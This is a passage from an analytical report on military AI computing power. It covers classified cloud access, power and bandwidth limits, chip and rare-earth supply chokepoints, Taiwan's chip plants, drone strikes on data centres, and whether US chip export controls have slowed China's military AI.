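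The word "sovereign" fits these leases awkwardly because private investors would own the buildings on the Army's land. The leases have also met local opposition. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary in May about the site's security, its demands on local infrastructure and its effects on the environment (Escobar (2026), in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). A month later, House members added language to their defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases (Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

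### Secrecy, electricity and radio links

Security rules have limited the Pentagon's classified work more than the supply of chips has. Processing secret data requires a building protected against eavesdropping, staff with clearances, and an "authority to operate", which is formal permission to run a piece of software on a given network. Ordinary commercial data centres don't meet these requirements. Networks at different levels of secrecy also have to stay separate, so the military can't use idle chips on an unclassified network to process a secret target list. Each network needs its own spare capacity for a crisis.

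The Pentagon can rent some of this capacity. Cloud companies already run data centres for secret work, and in the spring of 2026 the department was extending agreements with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and several AI developers to put leading models on classified networks, according to the news site goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Forty chips are easy to find, but the department still depended on Anthropic into 2026 because connecting a second model to those networks took so much work. In January Hegseth said that barriers to data sharing and authority to operate would count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Air University reports. Faster approval would probably give commanders more usable AI in the short run than another ten thousand chips.

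Electricity matters more as data centres grow. A five-server cluster for chat draws about as much power as a few dozen homes, which any base can supply. A three-gigawatt centre needs the output of about three large nuclear reactors, and nobody builds that much generation and transmission in a few months. A military could therefore own enough chips for such a centre but lack the electricity to run them.

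Running costs are another limit. The Pentagon buys most of its command software from the same operations and maintenance accounts that pay for flight hours and repairs, and the war with Iran drained them in 2026. Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request that June contained no dedicated money for AI software. He admits that his company, Onebrief, sells such software and would gain from a dedicated budget line. But his account of the funding shows how a command could have a new data centre and still be unable to pay for the software to run in it.

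Near the front, the radio link is usually the constraint, depending on what it has to carry. Ten thousand tokens of text take up about 40 kilobytes, which even a poor satellite connection can carry in seconds. One drone's video takes roughly 5 megabits per second, so a hundred drones need 500. A battalion with any connection at all can therefore send written questions to a distant data centre, but it has to analyse most of its video nearby.

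Containerised computers are meant to fill this gap. A container with 64 H100s could in theory handle all the chat in the million-user example. It would draw about 90 kilowatts, and a generator would burn nearly 600 litres of diesel a day to supply that. Trucks have to bring the fuel forward, and an enemy drone with an infrared camera can see the container's heat. Most units would do better with a few workstation cards and a smaller model.

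### Do weapons need advanced chips?

Most weapons don't use advanced chips. The Javelin anti-tank missile contains more than 200 chips and has been in service since 1996, long before the H100. Designers choose a weapon's parts years before production and keep them for decades, and they care more about steady supply and tolerance of heat and vibration than about speed. This is still largely true of drones that use AI, since a cheap module can already guide one to its target. Cutting a rival off from every chip above the 4,800 limit would leave almost all of its existing weapons working.

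Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used a version of this argument to play down the military risk of selling chips to China. He said that China doesn't need Nvidia chips to build its military and that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. But Nvidia earns money from those sales, and parts of the PLA seem to disagree with him. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports hundreds of PLA purchase requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

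In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s to work with DeepSeek and Qwen language models on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Another unit wanted a server with Nvidia's H20 chips to run simulations. In July 2024, a unit asked to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. These computers would help engineers design weapons and recognise an enemy's, rather than go inside the weapons themselves.

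Cyber operations also need data centres. A PLA unit in Anhui province asked in March 2025 for a training system that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration" of computer networks. An AI agent searching for weaknesses can try thousands of approaches, and a military with more chips can run more agents at once. Extra computing power therefore has direct military value in cyber operations, whereas a drone module that is already fast enough gains little from being faster.

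McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the requests do not show how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the documents require Chinese technology instead. The quantities requested are also small. Sixteen H100s, at the efficiency assumed above, could process about four billion tokens a day, enough for nearly 400,000 chat users. A military can do a lot of research with that many chips, and it doesn't need to train its own frontier model if it can run a civilian company's. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so even a PLA unit that runs them on Chinese hardware has benefited from American computing power.

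The case for treating data centres as a military resource therefore depends mainly on whether agents, simulation and cyber operations grow far beyond their 2026 level. If they do, the chips in civilian data centres will matter as much as those the armed forces own. A government whose companies have hundreds of thousands of top chips could requisition 40,000 in a war without affecting most customers. A government whose companies are already short of chips would have to take them from the laboratories that train the country's AI models.

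## Which states can cut off which supplies?

A government can requisition only the chips its companies were able to buy, and no country can make an advanced AI chip by itself. The United States and a few partners control the hardest steps in making one, so together they can keep the best chips from China. China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the small motors and batteries used in drones, so it can also do serious harm to the United States by withholding them. Either cut-off mainly slows production of new weapons and computers.

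### From design to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers use software to arrange them and check the circuit before it is made. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA had about three quarters of the market for this software in 2024. A newcomer would need manufacturers' data as well as good programmers, because the software has to predict how a circuit made in a particular factory will behave. Manufacturers share that data only with suppliers they trust.

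The factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer with light, one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Inside the machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the light onto the wafer, because a glass lens would absorb it. ASML took about two decades to turn early prototypes into machines fit for mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip.

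The light acts on photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Japanese companies hold about 90 percent of the photoresist market. Tiny impurities can ruin a wafer, so factories test a new coating for months before relying on it. Photoresist is a small part of a chip's cost, so buyers have little reason to risk a cheaper brand.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the leading AI chips. It had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the research company IDC, forecast a 44 percent share for the year, using a wider definition of the industry that includes companies that make chips they design themselves. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips alone is higher, at around 90 percent by common estimates.

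Manufacturing an advanced chip now takes more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*. If any failed step ruined the chip and each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of chips would survive 1,000 steps. If each step worked 99.99 percent of the time, 90 percent would survive. A competitor can buy many of the same machines and still lack the years of small corrections needed to raise its yield that much.

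TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a single base. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thin memory chips connected by thousands of vertical wires. Two South Korean companies make most of it. According to SamMobile (2026), SK hynix had 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33 percent, and the American company Micron had 18 percent. Samsung's share was 21 percent a quarter earlier, so buyers can switch quickly among these three suppliers, but they can't easily find a fourth.

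China is catching up faster in ordinary chips than in the most advanced ones. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts the Chinese company CXMT at 10 percent of the market for DRAM, standard computer memory, up from 4 percent a year earlier. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is also closing on Samsung in revenue from contract manufacturing, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), but much of SMIC's revenue comes from older kinds of chip.

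Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning so few suppliers control it that one of them can cut others off. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments can each refuse exports. American export rules reach further because they can also cover foreign products made with American software or parts. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds its light sources in San Diego.

### Minerals and drone parts

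China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Most are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates the metals slightly further. The process is expensive and leaves toxic waste, and most Western companies abandoned it when Chinese refineries undercut them.

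The best permanent magnets contain neodymium, a rare earth. They weaken when hot, but adding a little dysprosium or terbium prevents this. Missiles use such magnets to move their fins, and drones use them in their motors.

China produces almost all newly refined gallium and more than half of the germanium, neither of which is a rare earth. Gallium goes into the chips of modern radars, and germanium goes into the lenses of thermal cameras and the cores of fibre-optic cables, including the cables that now guide many Ukrainian drones. A country can't open a gallium mine, because producers extract the metal in tiny amounts while refining aluminium. Most germanium is also a by-product, recovered from zinc refineries and coal ash.

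A drone maker can depend on China even if its software and chips come from elsewhere. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its only battery supplier and rationed customers to one battery per drone for months. Batteries are far easier to make than AI chips, but a country can hurt a company that has only one supplier even without a technical monopoly.

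### China's export controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, after the United States and its partners had restricted chip technology. It later added other materials, including graphite, antimony and tungsten. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States. At the same time it banned exports of all dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

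In October 2025 China announced its widest controls so far. Baskaran (2025) warned in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the controls covered products with even trace Chinese content. A factory in Germany would have needed Beijing's permission to sell a magnet containing Chinese rare earths to a customer in Texas. China suspended these controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month. It then extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

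| Announced | Materials | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium, germanium | Export licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Ban on exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | All dual-use items | Ban on exports to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Export licence | In force |
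| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, battery technology, foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Export licence | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore helps American carmakers more than American arms makers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on military users survived the November extension. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, made the same point in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce was also due to expire on 10 January. In late November the United States said it planned a new 20 percent tariff on China.

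A study cited in The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026) found that more than 28,000 components in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems contain at least one of four minerals whose supply China dominates. American restrictions on using Chinese minerals in weapons take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Pentagon has told contractors that it will waive them, according to *Pentagon Intends to Allow Use of Chinese Critical Minerals Despite Official Ban* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which cites Bloomberg. The waiver suggests that the Pentagon cannot easily buy these minerals elsewhere.

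To reduce this dependence, the Pentagon requested $48.7 billion for critical minerals in fiscal 2027. Of that, $24.3 billion would expand industrial capacity, $6.4 billion would support mining, processing and recycling, and $18.0 billion would go to the National Defense Stockpile, a government reserve of materials for emergencies. All of it was in the stalled $350 billion bill.

Supply is a bigger obstacle than money to stockpiling the scarcest metals. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, which would cost $40 million even at $2,000 a kilogram. The stockpile has enough funds to buy decades of supply, but China is almost the only seller and forbids sales for military purposes. New refineries would solve that problem, but they take years to build and may lose money whenever China allows exports and prices fall.

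### How a central position becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Newcomers to a network gain most by joining where others have already joined, so a few hubs tend to end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". It can also learn what others are doing by monitoring traffic through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect".

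One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive money for its oil. American officials had already been using SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding.

China can block a mineral export by refusing the licence application or leaving it unanswered. Exporters must also state who will use the material and for what, so China learns from the steady flow of applications which foreign factories depend on its minerals.

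Cutting off a supply encourages others to build substitutes. The shortage lasts roughly as long as a substitute takes to build, minus the time that existing stocks last. If a refinery takes four years to build and the target has one year of stocks, the shortage lasts three years. If a warning leads the target to start building two years before the cut-off, the shortage lasts only one year. A government therefore weakens its next threat each time it carries one out, and even a threat it never carries out can have this effect.

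South Korea's experience fits this reasoning. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. South Korea subsidised its own producers, and its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 percent within two years. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but its companies did not recover those sales. South Korean factories still relied heavily on Japan for the most advanced photoresist, which is harder to make.

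Japan has been slow to replace Chinese rare earths. China held back supplies during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian producer. Its dependence on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. In January 2026, after a quarrel over Taiwan, China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82 percent in the first half of the year, according to a headline beside Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making Japan look dependent. But if the figure is right, Japan had still not replaced China's supply of one of the most important metals for weapons after fifteen years of effort.

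The United States and China both now have reason to hesitate before cutting off supplies. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the United States has been reluctant to retaliate against China while it depends on Chinese minerals. For example, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May 2025, then dropped the restriction in July as part of a deal that also eased the flow of rare earths. Short truces suit China fairly well, because it can still threaten to cut off minerals while its cheap exports discourage investors from building refineries elsewhere.

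### Do Taiwan's chip plants protect it?

Taiwan is the hardest case because a war there could close the most important hub in the chip supply chain, even if no one intended to cut off supplies. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

People who call Taiwan's chip plants a "silicon shield" argue that the plants deter a Chinese attack. China also buys chips from Taiwan, so a war would damage its own electronics industry, and the United States has more reason to defend an island whose chips it can't easily replace. An invader couldn't simply capture the plants and keep them running, because they need Dutch engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software, all of which would stop arriving.

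Others think the plants make war more likely. Some argue that China might invade to seize them, but the plants would soon stop working. A stronger argument is that China would lose less than the United States if the plants were destroyed, because American rules already keep it from having its best AI chips made at TSMC. A Chinese leader who expected AI to decide the long-term balance of power might see that as an advantage. But China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, and the damage to its trade would go well beyond chips.

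The plants may also make little difference to whether China attacks. The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and Morris Chang didn't found TSMC until 1987. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when the island's chips mattered far less to the world. On this view, China's decision would depend mainly on politics in Taipei and on whether the PLA could land an army and keep it supplied. This seems the most plausible explanation of why China would start a war, although the chips could still affect how strongly the United States responded. The peace so far is consistent with all three arguments, so it doesn't show which is right.

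### Moving the plants

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on 4 December 2026, as part of a $265 billion investment. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that only the first plant is making chips in volume, using a 4-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer processes). TSMC expects the second plant to make 3-nanometre chips in volume from the second half of 2027, about five years after it began doing so in Taiwan. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips at the third by the end of the decade.

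A chip factory still needs a lot of work after its building is finished. Builders completed the structure of TSMC's second Arizona plant in 2025, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the date for moving equipment in. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. TSMC then has to get all of them working together.

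Packaging is further behind. TrendForce (2025) reported that the first chips made in Arizona for Nvidia and other customers went to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until that plant or another company's can package these chips, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up AI chips made in America.

About 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona once it finishes the plants it had announced by early 2026, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has since said it intends to build several more, but most of its advanced production would still stay in Taiwan into the 2030s. The United States has used its market power to speed up the move. In January 2026 Focus Taiwan relayed a report that TSMC would commit to at least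 five more plants in talks that could lower American tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. If the silicon shield works, Taiwan is giving up part of it in exchange for lower tariffs.

### Attacks on data centres

An enemy can also cut off computing power by attacking the buildings that hold the chips. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American campaign against Iran began, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third centre in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. These were apparently the first military strikes on a large American cloud company's data centres.

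Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones, usually three, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. The attack disabled two zones in the Emirates at once, more than the design allowed for, and banks and other businesses lost services. Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was a target because of its supposed support for the American military. The known damage fell mainly on civilian customers, so the strikes are stronger evidence that data centres are vulnerable than that attacking them weakens an army.

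The costs favour the attacker. A hall with 10,000 top chips might cost about $500 million, at the earlier estimate of $50,000 per installed chip, while a Shahed drone costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. Air defences can protect a few large sites, but that leaves fewer for airfields and power stations. A military can also copy its data and models to a centre in another country, which protects the software as long as the cables and satellites still work.

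### States with neither chips nor frontier models

Most armed forces belong to countries that make neither advanced chips nor frontier models. Their risk of being cut off depends on what they buy. A supplier can switch off a cloud service in minutes. It can also stop sending chips or drone parts, but the buyer keeps those already delivered. Anyone may download the weights of an open model, and nobody can recall a copy from a computer that the buyer controls.

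Suppliers have already switched off services. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and the American company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to satellite images provided through a US government programme. The access returned within days. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel depended on a foreign company's terms of use even though it has one of the world's strongest technology industries.

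Access to American chips can also come with political conditions. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Chinese suppliers usually ask fewer questions about how a customer will use a drone, but Skydio's experience shows that Beijing will cut off a company over Taiwan. An army that buys Chinese drones may also struggle to link them to American networks. A state that buys from both powers gains some protection but has to run two sets of equipment that may not work together.

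France has done more than most countries to reduce its dependence on foreign AI, signing an agreement for its armed forces to use models from Mistral, a French company. But Mistral's models run largely on Nvidia chips, so France still depends on a foreign chip supplier. For some uses, a poorer country can protect itself more cheaply by downloading an open American or Chinese model, running it on a workstation card it already owns, and storing spare motors and batteries for its drones. It would still have to check the model for hidden faults, which is difficult even for experts. To run thousands of AI agents, it would also need chips that the United States or China was willing to sell.

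## Have chip export controls slowed China's military AI?

American export controls have left China with far fewer advanced AI chips than the United States and have probably slowed Chinese AI companies a little. There is hardly any evidence that they have slowed the PLA, which asks for so few chips that smugglers can easily supply them.

The controls can weaken the PLA only if they leave China with fewer chips, the shortage makes Chinese AI worse, and worse AI makes the PLA less effective.

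### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first broad limits on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The stated purpose was largely military. BIS said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such technology to produce weapons of mass destruction and to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". BIS also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, to keep China from building its own.

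The first limit covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the H800, which computes as fast as the H100. BIS closed this gap a year later. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed, added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip, and began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese companies' branches anywhere in the world. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a much slower processor but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself.

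American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration set out a worldwide licensing system in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system. It also stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory.

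BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions for H200 sales to China. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it sold in the United States, the buyers could not be military, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. The chips, made in Taiwan, therefore went through the United States first. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that this route let the US government collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

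Few H200s reached mainland China, because Beijing set its own limits. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but that most of what each could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

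The table uses the American measure of processing performance, on which chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence.

| Period | Fastest Nvidia AI chip on legal sale to China | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 5,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,800 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,400 |
| April to July 2025 | None | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,400 |
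| January to November 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 |
| Since mid-November 2026 | None shipping | – |

### The rules in December 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could legally rent one in a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits this. A supplier now needs a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Centres that already provide more than this to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on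 future supplies.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. BIS also formally repealed most of Biden's worldwide system. Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include the January policy on H200s, so Nvidia could presumably still apply to sell them.

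The aim of the export controls has widened since 2022. BIS now wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, whether or not the models have a military use.

### Does China have fewer chips?

China has less computing power than the United States. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent.

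China trails the United States in AI computing power because it lacks good chips, not electricity or buildings. According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), China will have more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and the United States 56, including centres that do no AI work. That puts the American lead in capacity at a little over two to one, while its lead in AI computing power is nearly five to one on Tao's figures.

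China's own factories cannot yet meet its demand for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. By Epoch's estimates, Huawei's output will have the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. These figures don't measure how much each country has, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and Nvidia sells worldwide. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot meet demand even at home and has shelved its plans to export.

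Memory is the main bottleneck. About half of Huawei's chips for 2026 use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 510,000 more depend on foreign HBM that the company stockpiled or smuggled, which leaves about 240,000, or 16 percent, with HBM made in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. The memory shortage is the clearest sign that the controls work, because Huawei would buy foreign HBM if it could.

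In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites that they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

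Comparing the biggest sites exaggerates the gap between the countries, but the comparison matters for training a large model, which works best with all the chips in one place. Huawei's chips also use more power than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power use of the site's computers at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. A real H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, even including its share of the cooling.

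### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have made up part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Those shares imply that China had about 9 percent of the world total, or two million H100-equivalents, less than the 15 percent Tao cites.

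The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and reporters say were smuggled, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that sent much of it on to China. Second, they estimated how many Chinese dealers sell restricted chips and how many each one sells. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so their estimate of the total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

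AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a newer, higher figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be over a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in September that the chips were still arriving, some through universities and others via Southeast Asia.

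Chinese customers could also rent Nvidia's newest chips abroad without any cap, although nobody could sell them those chips in China. How much computing power they rented is unknown. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of no cloud company that reports the figure to the public or the American government. The November rule seems to have had some effect already, since SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled.

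Since the beginning of 2026, China's shortage has been partly its own government's choice. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. They would add about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Even if the true number is much smaller, Beijing was turning away chips that Washington had approved for sale.

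### Do fewer chips make China's models worse?

The best Chinese models are only slightly behind the best American ones. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race" and cite GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two models with freely available weights. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator writing in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine as Washington restricts chips and rentals. These comparisons cover only released models.

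A lag of a few months is shorter than the chip gap would suggest. If the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold a year, a developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power would reach the same point about 14 months later. Chinese developers have done better than that, partly because they use their chips efficiently. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, chips that the first version of the controls still allowed. Meta used up to eight times as many H100s for Llama 3.1. Chinese companies also learn from published American research and reportedly train their models on the outputs of American ones.

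RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more total computing power, and argued that the total mattered more. A company can train one excellent model with a fairly small share of a country's chips. It needs many more to serve hundreds of millions of people, run large numbers of agents and test ideas for its next model. A chip shortage can therefore do a lot of harm that a ranking of the best models doesn't show.

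Chinese developers are also learning to do without Nvidia chips, with some difficulty. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, trains on Huawei chips. Software is a large part of the difficulty. Epoch AI describes the programs that run on Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

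The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, since engineers who spend months working around bad software have less time to improve their models. But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, and because the best ones are only three to nine months behind, the controls can have had only a modest effect on them.

### Does the shortage reach the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick's study of purchasing documents is the best public evidence on this question. They found hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed hardware, most of them for chips to install on site rather than rent. Only some of these chips were under export controls. The PLA also asks for language models developed in China, many of them trained on American-designed chips. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek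 to help command a group of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

These requests show demand, but they are weak evidence that a chip shortage is hurting the PLA, because a military buyer needs so few chips. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 could fit them in two servers. If 500 PLA units each wanted 16, they would need 8,000, equal to little more than 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in. Enough chips would therefore get through even if customs stopped 98 percent of the smuggling.

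The November rule has a similar weakness. A data centre abroad can rent a Chinese company up to the equivalent of 760 H100s without the new licence, nearly 50 times what the laboratory wanted. Other American rules restrict dealings with the Chinese military at any scale, but they work only if the cloud company knows who its customer really is.

Chip controls also don't restrict access to models that anyone can download. The laboratory planned to use two of them, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The first is probably a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after retraining Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. If so, a PLA laboratory was asking for hardware to run a partly American model within four months of the model's release.

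McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls still matter because private companies build China's best models and the PLA then adopts them, so slowing the companies should also slow the PLA. This is reasonable, but the delay may matter less than the PLA's other problems. A unit that lacks test standards, combat data and reliable radio links would gain little from getting a better language model nine months sooner. The argument is stronger for cyber operations and large simulations.

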